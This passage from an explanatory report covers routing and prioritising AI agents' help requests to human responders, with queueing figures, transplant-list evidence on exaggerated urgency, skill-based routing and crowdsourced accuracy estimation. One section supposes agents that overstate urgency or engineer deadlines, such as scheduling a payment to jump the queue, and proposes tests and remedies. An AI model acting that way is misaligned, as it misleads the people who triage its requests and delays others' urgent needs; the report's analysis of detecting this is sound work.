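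The theorem also assumes that urgency arises independently in each decision, and that the organisation knows how common it is. A power failure or an expired password breaks the first assumption, since a team may need all its tokens within ten minutes. To estimate how common urgency is, the organisation should use responders' judgments, because quotas based on past claims reward past exaggeration. Tokens should also belong to the agents' owner, since otherwise an agent could get more by starting other agents.

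### Checking claims and penalising false ones

A penalty deters a false claim if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the claim saves. In the honest queue, a false claim saves $2.09. If the organisation checks one claim in five and always recognises a false one, a fine above $10.43 is enough. But the saving grows as more requests claim urgency, reaching $6.86 when 90% do and $9.60 at most. A fine large enough to prevent false claims in the honest queue can therefore be too small to stop them once they are common. A fine above $48 works whatever other requesters do.

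Checkers also make mistakes, so too large a fine would deter honest requesters from claiming urgency. If checkers wrongly reject one in ten of the true claims they check, an urgent requester has a 2% chance of being fined. It would stop labeling its request urgent only if the fine exceeded about $1,040, so a fine well below that can deter liars without deterring honest requesters.

Checking whether a help request was urgent takes little extra work, because the responder reads each request anyway and can record the answer in a second. The responder should judge urgency by what the agent could have known when it asked. For example, a payment that looked fraudulent was a fair reason to claim urgency even if it turned out to be genuine.

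Instead of being fined, a team that makes a false claim can lose the urgent label for a number of requests. Without the label, a team with one urgent request in ten loses an average of $2.09 per request, the same amount that a false claim saves. If responders check every claim, a ban longer than one request deters such a team. If they check one claim in five, the ban has to last longer than five requests. A team that never has anything urgent has no true claims to lose, so a ban only limits how often it can cheat. Responders should still be able to move a request up during a ban, because the team's next request may be a real emergency.

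### Taking urgency from facts

The remaining remedy is to ignore the requester's opinion and grade urgency by outside facts, such as a bank's record of when a payment will go out. The table compares the four remedies when requesters differ.

| Remedy | If requesters differ in wealth | If they differ in need | If they differ in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Fails: a rich team's routine request can outbid a poor team's urgent one | Works: a team pays each time it needs priority | Works if the requester feels the cost |
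| Equal tokens | Works, unless teams can sell them | Fails: a team with 30% urgent requests and tokens for 10% leaves two thirds of them unmarked | Works: nobody can exceed the quota |
| Checks with penalties | Bans work; fines weigh less on the rich | Works | Works if checks are accurate and come in time |
| Observable facts | Works | Works for needs that somebody can measure | Works unless the requester can produce the fact |

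### Intensive care and the liver waiting list

Transplant waiting lists offer some of the best field evidence on exaggerated urgency, because a better place on the list can save a patient's life and the records are detailed. Before 1 March 2002, American patients in an intensive care unit (ICU) went ahead of all others on the local waiting list for a liver, and hospitals decided whom to admit to the ICU. From that date, priority depended on a score calculated from three blood tests, and being in the ICU no longer counted.

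*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the reform with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from an ICU fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although the average recipient was slightly sicker after the reform. The share fell from 26.8% to 14.1% in areas where several transplant centres shared a list, but only from 13.8% to 10.4% in areas with a single centre, which had no rival to overtake. After adjusting for other differences between areas, each additional centre was associated with a further fall of about 3.6 percentage points.

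Transplant recipients who came from an ICU also became sicker on average. Their average blood-test score, which is higher for sicker patients, rose from 26.0 to 31.3 in areas with several centres and from 29.4 to 30.7 in areas with one centre. Competing centres had apparently been putting healthier people in intensive care. Snyder also recounts allegations that some ICU patients at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university's transplant programme was eventually fined $2 million.

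Some of the fall would have occurred without any exaggeration, because fewer ICU patients would receive livers once they no longer went first, even if they all needed intensive care. That doesn't explain as well why the fall was larger where centres competed. Snyder cautions that the study doesn't show that competition caused the behaviour, since something else about those areas could have encouraged it.

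The false signals wasted intensive care, but they don't appear to have sent livers to the wrong patients. If healthier patients had been jumping the queue, recipients' average sickness would have risen more after the reform in areas with many centres than elsewhere, and it didn't. Snyder infers that each centre used the ICU for its own sickest patients, so the claims largely cancelled out. This is close to the case in the first table where everybody claims urgency, except that the centres also had clinical scores as a second source of information.

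Snyder also describes a 2004 study of heart transplants by Scanlon and others. Before 1999, patients in areas with more transplant centres were more likely to be in the most urgent category when they received a transplant. The association disappeared after a reform made that category less subjective.

### Devices and exceptions on the heart waiting list

On 18 October 2018, the United States replaced its three urgency tiers for adult heart patients with six. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, most candidates were in the top tier by then. The new tiers depended heavily on the kind of device supporting the patient's heart, which can be observed but is also a treatment the hospital chooses.

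Hospitals used balloon pumps, temporary devices that help the heart push blood around, more often after the reform. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients before and after the change, leaving out those on machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs. The share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, the average wait fell from 71 days to 19, and survival three years after transplant stayed about the same. The reform may have worked well even if some hospitals chose pumps to qualify patients for the tier. However, the two groups aren't quite alike, because the reform changed who counts as high-urgency.

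*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic, or congenital cardiomyopathies* reports that most patients with these conditions joined the list in the fourth urgency tier but had moved up to the second by the time they received a heart, apparently because they were given balloon pumps. Critics had objected beforehand that the new tiers depended on treatments that generally don't benefit such patients. These patients' transplant rates rose and their short-term results were no worse, but the study doesn't show who waited longer as a result.

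Hospitals can also ask for an exception, arguing that a patient is as sick as others in a higher tier. One aim of the reform was to make these requests rarer, but they became more common. The patient moves up as soon as the hospital applies, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, a preprint by Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), covers the 8,269 adults with such requests between October 2018 and December 2023. The boards approved 96.9% of applications. Applications took a median of 3 days to reach the board, and a quarter of the patients (2,087) received a heart before theirs arrived.

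Among them were 115 patients whose requests the boards later denied. Without the exceptions, those hearts could have gone to other candidates, and Ahn and colleagues counted 7,381 who were passed over. Of these, 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks, though most would not have received one of the 115 hearts anyway. The denials came too late to take the hearts back, and a check made after the benefit is received can deter false claims only through a penalty.

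A high approval rate doesn't prove that the claims were exaggerated. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that exception patients in the top two tiers died less often on the waiting list than others in the same tiers, but much more often than patients in lower ones. It concluded that their placement was roughly right. In the next two tiers, exception patients died more often than others in those tiers. Under the national board for children's hearts, 388 of 1,108 candidates were listed by exception. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* reports that the board approved nearly all requests that followed its written guidance. Hospitals that know the criteria may not submit weak cases.

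### Whether AI agents exaggerate

The transplant data are about hospitals that compete for scarce organs, so they don't show that AI agents exaggerate. The Anthropic engineer in Hochstein's account found agents' descriptions of urgency almost useless, but one person's impression doesn't establish how often agents overstate urgency, or why. Agents could produce the same useless label for different reasons.

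Training might teach agents to exaggerate their urgency. This happens if reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing quickly and simulated responders answer requests labeled urgent sooner. Developers can check whether their simulated responders do this, since this incentive is absent if they answer equally fast whatever the label.

An agent might also exaggerate urgency by imitating people. Language models learn from text in which people mark messages as urgent to get noticed, and a model could reproduce such phrases even where they bring no advantage.

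The agent may instead be miscalibrated, meaning it misjudges urgency without seeking an advantage. It may not know that the bank holds payments for a day, or it may overrate a blocked task because it sees no other. A miscalibrated agent can also underestimate urgency, so it would label some dangerous requests routine. An agent that exaggerates to get ahead should rarely do that, so understated requests are useful evidence of miscalibration.

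Snyder's comparison suggests an experiment. The organisation could tell a random half of its agents that the label no longer affects the order of answers, and make that true for them. Responders would judge the urgency of every request without seeing its label. If the agents in that half claim urgency less often than the others for requests of the same real urgency, they were responding to the advantage the label gave them. If both halves claim it equally often, a copied habit or miscalibration is more likely, although training may also have fixed the behaviour too firmly for a new instruction to change it.

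The remedy depends on whether an agent is miscalibrated or exaggerates to gain an advantage. A fine has no effect on a miscalibrated agent unless somebody uses it to correct the agent. The organisation can instead discount each agent's label by its past error rate, as in the corrected index of Lee and colleagues. This works less well against an agent that exaggerates to gain an advantage, because its error rate changes once its label is given less weight. Tokens may help in both cases, since they require only that an agent compare its own requests. An agent that rates everything 9 out of 10 might still be able to pick the two most important requests out of twenty.

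Facts from outside the agent are harder to exaggerate, but as with the balloon pumps, requesters may still manipulate the facts they control. If requests are ranked by the time left before harm, an agent could move up by scheduling a payment for 15 minutes from now and then asking whether to stop it. The grade should therefore use the deadline on the invoice or the one the customer set. If the agent chose the time itself, the system can postpone the payment until someone answers and rank the request as routine.

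## Routing requests to responders with different skills

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that any responder can answer any request. But a question about a contract clause needs a lawyer, and a lawyer can't help an agent with a failing server. Skill-based routing sends each request to a responder qualified for its type. The system has to choose among the free, qualified responders when a request arrives, and among the waiting requests they are qualified to answer when a responder becomes free.

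Call centres developed these methods largely because callers speak different languages. The centres identify the type of call from the number dialled or from a recorded menu. According to Gans and colleagues, callers can spend 30 seconds identifying themselves to the menu and then wait only a few seconds for a person. An AI agent can state the type in its request with almost no effort, though it may get the type wrong.

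### Four standard layouts

The two decisions depend on who can answer what. The table shows four common layouts and a usual rule for each.

| Layout | Who answers what | Where a new request goes | What a free responder takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | Each group answers one type | To its own group | The next request of that type |
| Overflow | One group answers one type, and a flexible group answers two | To the single-skill group first, if it can answer | Single-skill group: its own type. Flexible group: depends on the rule |
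| Chain | Each group answers its own type and a neighbouring one, and the last group links back to the first | To the type's main group, then to the neighbour | Its main type first, then the neighbouring one |
| Full cross-training | Everyone answers everything | To anyone who is free | The oldest or most urgent request |

The overflow rule in the third column follows a general principle. If two groups are free and one can do everything the other can and more, the request should go to the less flexible group, so that the more flexible group stays available for requests only it can answer.

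Cross-training reduces the number of people needed but makes each one more expensive. Gans and colleagues give the example of a call centre that could meet its targets with either five people for one type of call and ten for another, or 13 people trained in both. The second option is cheaper if a cross-trained person costs less than about 15% more than a specialist.

### Most of the benefit from a little flexibility

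The best-known study of partial flexibility, Jordan and Graves's *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (1991, published in a journal in 1995), simulated ten car plants and ten car models. Each plant could build 100 units. Demand for each model averaged 100 units, with a standard deviation of 40, and was independent of demand for the others. Production was set after demand was known, and unmet demand was lost.

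| Which plants build which models | Expected sales |
|---|---|
| Each plant builds one model | 853 |
| Each builds two, in five separate pairs of plants | 896 |
| Each builds two, in one closed chain | 950 |
| Every plant builds every model | 954 |

The closed chain achieved 96% of the gain from full flexibility, while the five pairs achieved only 43% with the same number of models per plant. Adding the chain's last link, from the final model to the first plant, raised sales from 929 to 950. In a case study based on real vehicles and plants, with adjusted figures, six new links gave 94% of the benefit of building all 16 models in all eight plants, which would have required 110 new links.

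A chain of overlapping skills lets spare capacity in one area relieve a surge in another, even if no responder knows both. For example, one group of responders might answer billing and refund questions, a second refunds and privacy, a third privacy and security, and a fourth security and billing. If billing requests surge while privacy is quiet, the second group can take over refunds and the third can take over security, so the first and fourth can spend all their time on billing. Each group's two skills can also be similar, which makes training easier.

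Jordan and Graves measured sales lost in a year, but a help request is usually delayed rather than lost. Wallace and Whitt (2005) studied the equivalent question for telephone queues in *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing*. In their simulations, a call centre where each person had two suitably combined skills performed almost as well as one where everybody had every skill, with nearly the same number of staff.

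A companion study, *Analyzing Skill-Based Routing Call Centers Using Discrete-Event Simulation and Design Experiment* (Mazzuchi and Wallace, 2004), simulated 60 staff handling four types of call that lasted 10 minutes on average. Each type was the main skill of 15 people. In the two-skill version, each group of 15 was split evenly among the other three types for a second skill. A new call went to the free person most skilled in that type, with ties going to whoever had been idle longest. A person who became free took a waiting call of their main type if there was one, and otherwise one of their second type.

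Mazzuchi and Wallace varied the volume of every call type over three levels, for total loads of 48, 54 and 66 erlangs. Two skills gave nearly the same results as four at every load and on every measure. The Erlang C formula suggests how much was at stake. At 54 erlangs, with unlimited waiting room, four separate groups of 15 would have a mean wait of 4 minutes, and one pool of 60 would have a mean wait of 32 seconds. (The simulated centre had only ten waiting places, so its own waits differ.)

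Both studies assumed that each person is equally fast at all their skills. The assumption matters because staff with more skills spent less of their time on their main one. Someone who learned privacy law last month will probably answer questions about it more slowly than the billing questions they have answered for years.

Mathematical work also supports partial flexibility for groups close to full capacity. Gans and colleagues describe Harrison and Lopez's conditions under which groups with overlapping skills behave like one very fast responder. Even an overflow layout with a single flexible group can meet these conditions, but that group must have enough time to handle the surplus work, so one cross-trained person cannot link two teams of 50.

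### When generalists are slower

In this example, two specialists have separate queues. Each receives 8 requests an hour of their own type and needs 6 minutes per answer. The table compares them with two generalists who share one queue of 16 requests an hour.

| Arrangement | Mean wait | Mean time until the answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists, separate queues | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
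| Two generalists, equally fast | 10.7 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| Two generalists, 10% slower | 22.7 minutes | 29.3 minutes |
| Two generalists, 20% slower | 85 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Two generalists, 25% slower | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The gain from sharing a queue disappears when the generalists take about 11% longer, compared with about a fifth longer in the ten-person pool.

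Much of this loss comes from making everyone a generalist all the time. The specialists could instead keep their own request types and help each other only when they have no requests of their own. If each takes 20% longer on the other's requests, the pair finishes between 18.3 and 20 requests an hour whenever two or more are present. The mean time to a complete answer is then between 17 and 27 minutes, compared with 30 for separate specialists and 92 for slow generalists. This assumes they can hand a request back, with no time lost, when one of their own arrives or the right specialist becomes free. In practice, handing back a half-read request does lose time, which is a reason to help only when the other queue is long.

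A similar choice arises when people have the same skills but different speeds. Suppose an expert answers in 6 minutes and a junior colleague in 20. A request that arrives when the expert is busy and no others are waiting should wait for the expert, who will finish it in about 12 minutes. If three requests are waiting, the expert would finish the last after 24 minutes, so giving one of them to the junior saves 4 minutes in total. Requests that arrive later also gain from the shorter queue, so it can be worth using the junior when fewer than three are waiting.

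Armony and Mandelbaum (2004), in *Design, staffing and control of large service systems*, describe the general form of this rule. The fastest free person gets the next request once the queue reaches a threshold, which is higher for slower people. They proved that very large pools can drop the thresholds, because giving each request to the fastest free person comes close to the shortest possible wait. This policy gives the fastest people the least rest. They also assume every answer is equally good, so their result doesn't apply where the junior is also more often wrong.

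### Keeping specialists free for hard requests

Many call centres give each group a fixed list of priorities, and a free person takes the first type on the list that has a request waiting. Such lists can fail badly. For example, a team might have a reviewer who can approve only routine commands and a security engineer who can both approve routine commands and answer security questions. Each hour, 9 routine requests and 8 security questions arrive, and each takes 6 minutes. Together the two people can answer 20 requests an hour, more than the 17 that arrive.

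If the engineer always takes routine requests first, perhaps because they hold up more agents, the reviewer is idle 38% of the time. The engineer then has only 72% of their time left for security questions, which need 80%, so the security queue keeps growing by 0.8 requests an hour. This happens even if the engineer gives routine work back whenever the reviewer is free. If the engineer takes security questions first, both queues stay finite. Gans and colleagues cite a proof by Stolyar that, in a layout with two groups and three types of call, every fixed list of priorities lets a queue grow without limit under some conditions where another rule would keep the queues finite.

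A threshold avoids the problem and still lets the engineer help with a rush. The engineer could approve routine commands only while at least four are unanswered, including the one the reviewer is handling. That takes 15% of the engineer's time and leaves 85% for security. According to Gans and colleagues, Bell and Williams proved that a rule of this type is close to optimal for an overflow layout near full capacity. The right threshold depends on arrival rates and answering times, so the organisation has to recalculate it when they change.

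A threshold can also be based on how many responders are free. Gans and colleagues report that call centres which mix telephone calls with e-mail do well if staff take an e-mail only while enough colleagues remain free for the next call. Likewise, a security team could accept routine approvals only while at least two members are free. This applies the reserve for urgent requests, described earlier, to responders with a particular skill.

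#### Weighing cost and speed for each responder

The generalized c-mu rule from the section on priorities extends to responders with different skills. Of the waiting request types they can answer, each free responder takes the one with the highest cost of another minute's delay divided by the time that responder would need. Suppose the cost of another minute rises by 10 cents for each minute a refund has waited, and by 5 cents for each minute a coding question has. A finance specialist needs 2 minutes for a refund and 10 for a coding question, while an engineer needs 12 and 5. The finance specialist takes a coding question only if it has waited more than ten times as long as the oldest refund. The engineer takes a refund only if it has waited at least 1.2 times as long as the oldest coding question.

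Mandelbaum and Stolyar proved that this rule is close to optimal when responders are near full capacity and their skills overlap enough. Unlike thresholds, it needs no information about arrival rates. The proof assumes that delay does no harm at first, so it doesn't cover cases where harm builds at a constant rate from the start.

#### Fixed queue ratios

Organisations that can't quantify the harm of delay may still know how long each type of request should wait relative to the others. Fixed-queue-ratio routing, which Gurvich and Whitt proposed for large call centres, uses such targets. Each type gets a fixed share of the total queue, and a free responder takes a request from the type they can answer whose queue most exceeds its share.

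The shares follow from Little's law. If security questions arrive 20 times an hour and routine ones 60 times, and security questions should wait a third as long, the queues should be in the ratio 20 × 1 to 60 × 3, or 1 to 9. When 2 security questions and 8 routine ones are waiting, the targets are 1 and 9. The security queue is one over its target, so a responder who can answer both types takes a security question. Gurvich and Whitt proved that in large pools the queues stay close to these proportions, so the waits stay close to the intended ratio. Their proof assumes that answering time depends on who answers, not on the type of request. With only a few responders, the queues will often be far from the targets.

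Computing the exact best routing rule for a real organisation usually takes too long, as it does for large robot fleets. In May 2026, Ata and Kasikaralar (2026) were still developing approximate methods for service systems of this size.

### Referral from a first responder to a specialist

Sometimes nobody can tell who should answer a request until someone has tried to answer it. Many help desks therefore first send each request to a gatekeeper, a less specialised person who solves what they can and refers the rest.

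Suppose a gatekeeper spends 4 minutes on each request, and a specialist would need 10 minutes for any of them. If the gatekeeper solves 70%, the mean working time per request is 4 + 0.3 × 10, or 7 minutes. Having the gatekeeper try first saves working time overall if the chance of success is above 4/10. In a 2003 paper on gatekeepers, Shumsky and Pinker assumed that this chance falls as problems get more complex, so the gatekeeper should immediately refer problems above a certain level of complexity.

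Saving working time doesn't guarantee a faster answer. The table compares one gatekeeper and one specialist with two specialists who share a queue, at an assumed rate of 9.6 requests an hour.

| Arrangement | Specialist's utilization | Mean time to answer, all requests | Mean time to answer, referred requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists, no gatekeeper | 80% | 28 minutes | – |
| Gatekeeper solves 70% | 48% | 17 minutes | 30 minutes |
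| Gatekeeper solves 60% | 64% | 22 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Gatekeeper solves 50% | 80% | 36 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Gatekeeper solves 40% | 96% | 161 minutes | 261 minutes |

If the gatekeeper solves 50% of requests, each request needs 9 minutes of work instead of 10, but answers take longer because one person can be idle while requests wait for the other. The gatekeeper has to solve about 55% for answers to arrive as quickly as they would with two specialists. Even at 70%, hard requests take slightly longer than without a gatekeeper because they wait in two queues.

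#### Wrong referrals

A gatekeeper can refer a request they could have solved. If they do this with one in seven solvable requests, the 70% in the table drops to 60%, and every hard request waits longer for the specialist. A gatekeeper can also choose the wrong specialist, who has to read the request before sending it on to a second queue.

A gatekeeper's worst mistake is to answer a hard request wrongly instead of referring it, but this mistake improves the reported figures. If the gatekeeper closes a third of the hard requests with wrong answers, the share recorded as solved rises from 70% to 80%, and the mean time to answer falls from 17 minutes to 14. Specialists should therefore check a sample of the requests that gatekeepers close. Rewarding gatekeepers for few referrals encourages such wrong answers. Shumsky and Pinker found that bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce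 the best referrals, and that a bonus for the number of customers served may be needed as well.

#### When to stop trying

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a gatekeeper who works through an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the gatekeeper can try the next solution or transfer the customer to a specialist. A cold transfer puts the customer in the specialist's queue without any explanation, while in a warm transfer the gatekeeper stays to pass on what they have learned. The best choice depends on how many solutions have failed and on how busy both the gatekeeper and the specialist are.

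Whether a gatekeeper should make another attempt at a request or transfer it to a specialist depends on how many people are waiting for each. In a simplified example, the attempt takes 3 minutes and has a 30% chance of success. It delays the current request and the n others waiting behind it, adding 3 × (1 + n) minutes of delay in total. If the specialist is free and would take 10 minutes, the attempt saves 0.3 × 10, or 3 minutes on average, which makes up for the delay only if nobody else is waiting for the gatekeeper. If the specialist is busy and has two others waiting, a transferred request would take about 40 minutes. The attempt then saves 12 minutes on average, which makes up for the delay with up to three others waiting for the gatekeeper. In Dada and colleagues' numerical tests, a simpler rule of transferring customers once the waiting room was half full came close to the best policy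 over a range of arrival rates.

Dada and colleagues also surveyed customers, who preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer. An agent presumably has no such preference, but it benefits if the specialist knows what has already failed. In the table row where the gatekeeper solves 60%, suppose a one-minute summary saves the specialist 3 minutes of reading. If times stay roughly exponential, referred requests then take about 28 minutes instead of 39, and the average over all requests falls from 22 minutes to about 20. Writing the summary takes the gatekeeper time, so it helps less if the gatekeeper is busier than the specialist.

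The gatekeeper can also be software. Dada and colleagues interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs help desks for universities, where chatbots and employees both handle requests before the universities' own experts see them. A chatbot can handle almost unlimited requests at once, so nobody queues for it. In their numerical examples, adding a chatbot didn't always reduce the number of employees. In some cases, it meant the best policy was for employees to provide higher-quality service.

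### When the only expert is busy

If the one qualified person is busy and a less expert colleague is free, the agent can wait or accept the colleague's answer. Let W be the extra minutes of waiting, d the delay cost per minute and H the harm from a wrong answer. If the expert is wrong with probability e₁ and the colleague with probability e₂, the colleague's answer is better on average when

(e₂ − e₁) × H < d × W.

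For example, an agent asks whether a database change is safe. An expert is free in 40 minutes and is wrong 2% of the time, while a colleague is free now and is wrong 8% of the time. A wrong answer costs $5,000, so the colleague's higher error rate costs $300 on average. If the only loss is the agent's paused time, at 50 cents a minute, waiting costs $20 and the agent should wait for the expert. If the change would end an outage that costs $12 a minute, waiting costs $480 and the colleague should answer. The two options cost the same when each minute of waiting costs $7.50.

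A third option is for the colleague to answer now and the expert to check the answer later. Suppose the expert's check catches three quarters of the colleague's mistakes, and a mistake caught after 40 minutes costs $800 instead of $5,000. The table gives the expected cost of each option, excluding the cost of the responders' time.

| Option | Paused agent, $0.50 a minute | Outage, $12 a minute |
|---|---|---|
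| Wait for the expert | $120 | $580 |
| Accept the colleague's answer | $400 | $400 |
| Accept it now, expert checks later | $148 | $148 |

The check is valuable only if someone can still undo most of the damage when the expert gets to it. If a change can't be reversed, a mistake caught later costs the full $5,000, so the third option costs as much as the second. The colleague could still approve a reversible part of the work, such as restoring service from a backup copy, and leave the rest for the expert. If a law or internal rule reserves a decision for a particular person, as with some medical or financial approvals, a colleague can't make it, and the organisation needs a second authorised person or a safe default.

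The comparison so far treats each request separately, but a request sent to the expert also delays the next one. When more requests need the expert than the expert can answer, the expert should spend their time on the requests where their answer reduces expected harm the most per minute, which may not be the hardest or the most expensive ones. If a 30-minute review of the database change reduces expected harm by $300, it saves $10 a minute. A 3-minute question about a tax code, where a wrong answer costs $400 and the expert cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, saves $60, or $20 a minute. The tax question should go to the expert first, provided that both can wait equally well.

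These calculations assume that error rates don't change. But people get better at the kinds of request they receive, and Ryder, Heitz and Ross (2008), in *Knowledge Management in Call Centers*, describe routing that ignores this learning as myopic. If an organisation sends every database question to its one expert, nobody else gets practice at answering them. Letting a colleague answer the questions where a mistake can be undone, with the expert checking, takes some of the expert's time now but may eventually shorten the expert's queue.

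## Learning which responder is good at what

In the database example, the expert was wrong 2% of the time and the colleague 8%. Organisations rarely have such figures and have to estimate them from past answers, but for many requests nobody ever establishes the right answer.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 for cases where several clinicians had classified the same patients. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe it as two alternating steps. One step estimates each person's error rates from the current best guesses at the true answers. The other uses those error rates to re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to people who make fewer errors. The full model has a confusion matrix for each person, but the example below uses a single accuracy figure for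 each.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge whether the same 100 commands are safe to run. All three agree on 45. Ana is outvoted on 13, and Ben and Carla on 21 each. If the majority is always right, Ana is 87% accurate, and Ben and Carla are each 79% accurate.

The next step is to reconsider a command that Ana calls unsafe and Ben and Carla call safe. These three answers have probability 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038 if the command is unsafe, and 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081 if it is safe. If safe and unsafe commands are equally common, Ana is right with probability 0.038/(0.038 + 0.081), or 32%. By the same calculation, the majority has an 87% chance of being right when it outvotes Ben or Carla, and a unanimous answer has a 99% chance.

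Averaging these probabilities over the 100 commands gives new accuracy estimates of 85% for Ana and 74% for Ben and Carla, which completes one update. After many more updates, the estimates settle at 90%, 70% and 70%. When Ana disagrees with both Ben and Carla, her answer then has a 62% chance of being right, so the method chooses it over the majority's.

Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would fit the same votes equally well, with every answer reversed. The method therefore has to assume that people are right more often than wrong. Karger and colleagues note that it also depends on the starting guess and that nobody had proved how well it performs.

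The riskiest assumption is that people make mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carla are still right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because they follow the same outdated guide. They now outvote Ana on 34 commands and agree with her on the other 66. The method rates both of them at 100% and Ana at 66%, and further updates don't change these ratings. Karger and colleagues suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. That may work for judging which images are suitable for children, but not for judging whether a command will delete a database.

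### How many answers a request needs

Karger and colleagues asked how many answers per task a requester must buy to reach a target error rate. In their model, tasks have two possible answers, and each worker has a fixed probability p of being right on any task. The quality of the crowd is

q = average of (2p − 1)².

A worker who is always right contributes 1 to the average, and one who guesses contributes 0.

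Their algorithm first assigns tasks to batches at random, with the same number of tasks per batch and the same number of workers per task. After collecting the answers, it alternates between two calculations, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. It adds up the answers to each task, weighted by the workers' reliability scores, then raises a worker's score for each answer that matches the current estimate and lowers it for each that doesn't. It weights each answer using only the worker's answers to other tasks, so that no answer counts as evidence for itself.

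If there are many tasks and each worker does at least 1 + 1/q of them, where q measures the quality of the crowd, (32/q) × ln(2/ε) answers per task are provably enough for an error rate of ε. In the worst case, majority voting needs a number of answers that grows with 1/q², so it needs many more when the crowd is poor.

The formula is a poor guide to how many answers a task actually needs. Suppose 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, so q is 0.3. Even a requester who knew which workers were reliable would have to guess when only guessers had answered a task, and would be wrong half the time. With n answers per task, that requester's error rate is ½ × 0.7ⁿ, so reaching 1% takes 11 answers. Majority voting takes about 55, and the formula guarantees success only with 565. In simulations with the same q, the algorithm began to beat majority voting at five answers per task. In a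 test with 28 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, it began to do so at about eight.

The gap between 11 and 55 shows how valuable it is to know who is reliable. But no organisation will send every help request to 11 people. Instead, an organisation could send a small sample of requests to several responders to estimate their accuracy, and send each remaining request to one person.

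Karger and colleagues also proved that, for the worst mix of workers, choosing each new worker's tasks based on earlier answers reduces the number of answers needed by at most a constant factor. They attribute this to crowd workers being strangers who may never return. An organisation's responders do return, so it can learn who is good and send them more work. The model also assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that each worker is equally accurate on all of them, so matching tasks to workers' skills would gain nothing.

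### Assigning tasks while learning who can do them

Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, allowed each worker to have a different skill for each type of task. Workers arrive one at a time, and the requester has a limited number of tasks of each type. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For a set fraction of arrivals, give each worker the type of task they have done least often.
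2. Average each worker's results for each type.
3. Use these averages to set a price for each type, which is higher when many workers do it well and few such tasks are available.
4. Give each later arrival the type with the highest estimated skill minus price.

The penalty on easy tasks keeps experts away from them. Suppose an expert scores 95% on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, while a novice scores 90% and 50%. If the expert arrives first and takes the easy task, the novice is left with the hard one, and their scores add up to 145. A 20-point penalty lowers the expert's score on easy tasks to 75 and the novice's to 70. The expert then takes the hard task, the novice takes the easy one, and their scores before the penalty add up to 180.

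Ho and Vaughan proved that, with high probability, the algorithm achieves at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2ε) of the best possible total, where γ is the fraction of arrivals spent on learning and ε is the average error of the skill estimates. With γ at 10% and ε at 5%, the guaranteed minimum is 81%. The proof requires workers to arrive in random order and return often, and the requester to see immediately how good each answer is.

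Ho and Vaughan tested the algorithm by having 612 people on Mechanical Turk sort pictures of ellipses. Each person did all eight kinds of task, so they could replay the data under any assignment rule. When the tasks differed in difficulty, rules that gave each worker their best task did well at first but used up the easy tasks, leaving hard ones for people who couldn't do them. When each worker had one speciality and all specialities were equally in demand, these simple rules did almost as well as the algorithm.

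Estimating each responder's skill at many types of request takes a lot of data. Distinguishing a responder who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time takes about 200 checked answers from each, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ten responders and four types of request would require about 8,000 checked answers, so an organisation should start with a few broad types.

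For many tasks, nobody can check an answer immediately. Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan (2013), in *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, therefore collect several answers per task and measure skill with test tasks whose answers the requester already knows. Each new worker completes some test tasks of every type and states how many more tasks they are willing to do. The algorithm then assigns the worker the tasks where their answers would add the most.

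Each answer's weight is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is now the worker's accuracy on that type. The error rate stays below ε if the sum of (2p − 1)² over the people who answered is at least 2 × ln(1/ε). For a 5% error rate the sum must reach 6, which takes 10 people with 90% accuracy or 38 with 70% accuracy. This condition can require more people than necessary, since a simple majority of three people with 90% accuracy is wrong only 2.8% of the time. In experiments with artificial data, choosing assignments this way helped when workers' skills or the tasks varied.

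### Deferring to one of several experts

In the crowdsourcing models, a person answers every task. In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases when to pass a case on and to whom. For each option, it adds the expected harm from a wrong answer to any fee for consulting a person, then compares the totals. The table treats the AI agent's own answer as an option without a fee.

| Who decides | Chance of error | Fee | Expected cost if an error costs $200 | Expected cost if an error costs $2,000 |
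|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 10% | $0 | $20 | $200 |
| A generalist | 4% | $5 | $13 | $85 |
| A specialist | 1% | $25 | $27 | $45 |

The generalist should decide the case where an error costs less, and the specialist the one where it costs more. If an error cost only $50, the agent should decide alone.

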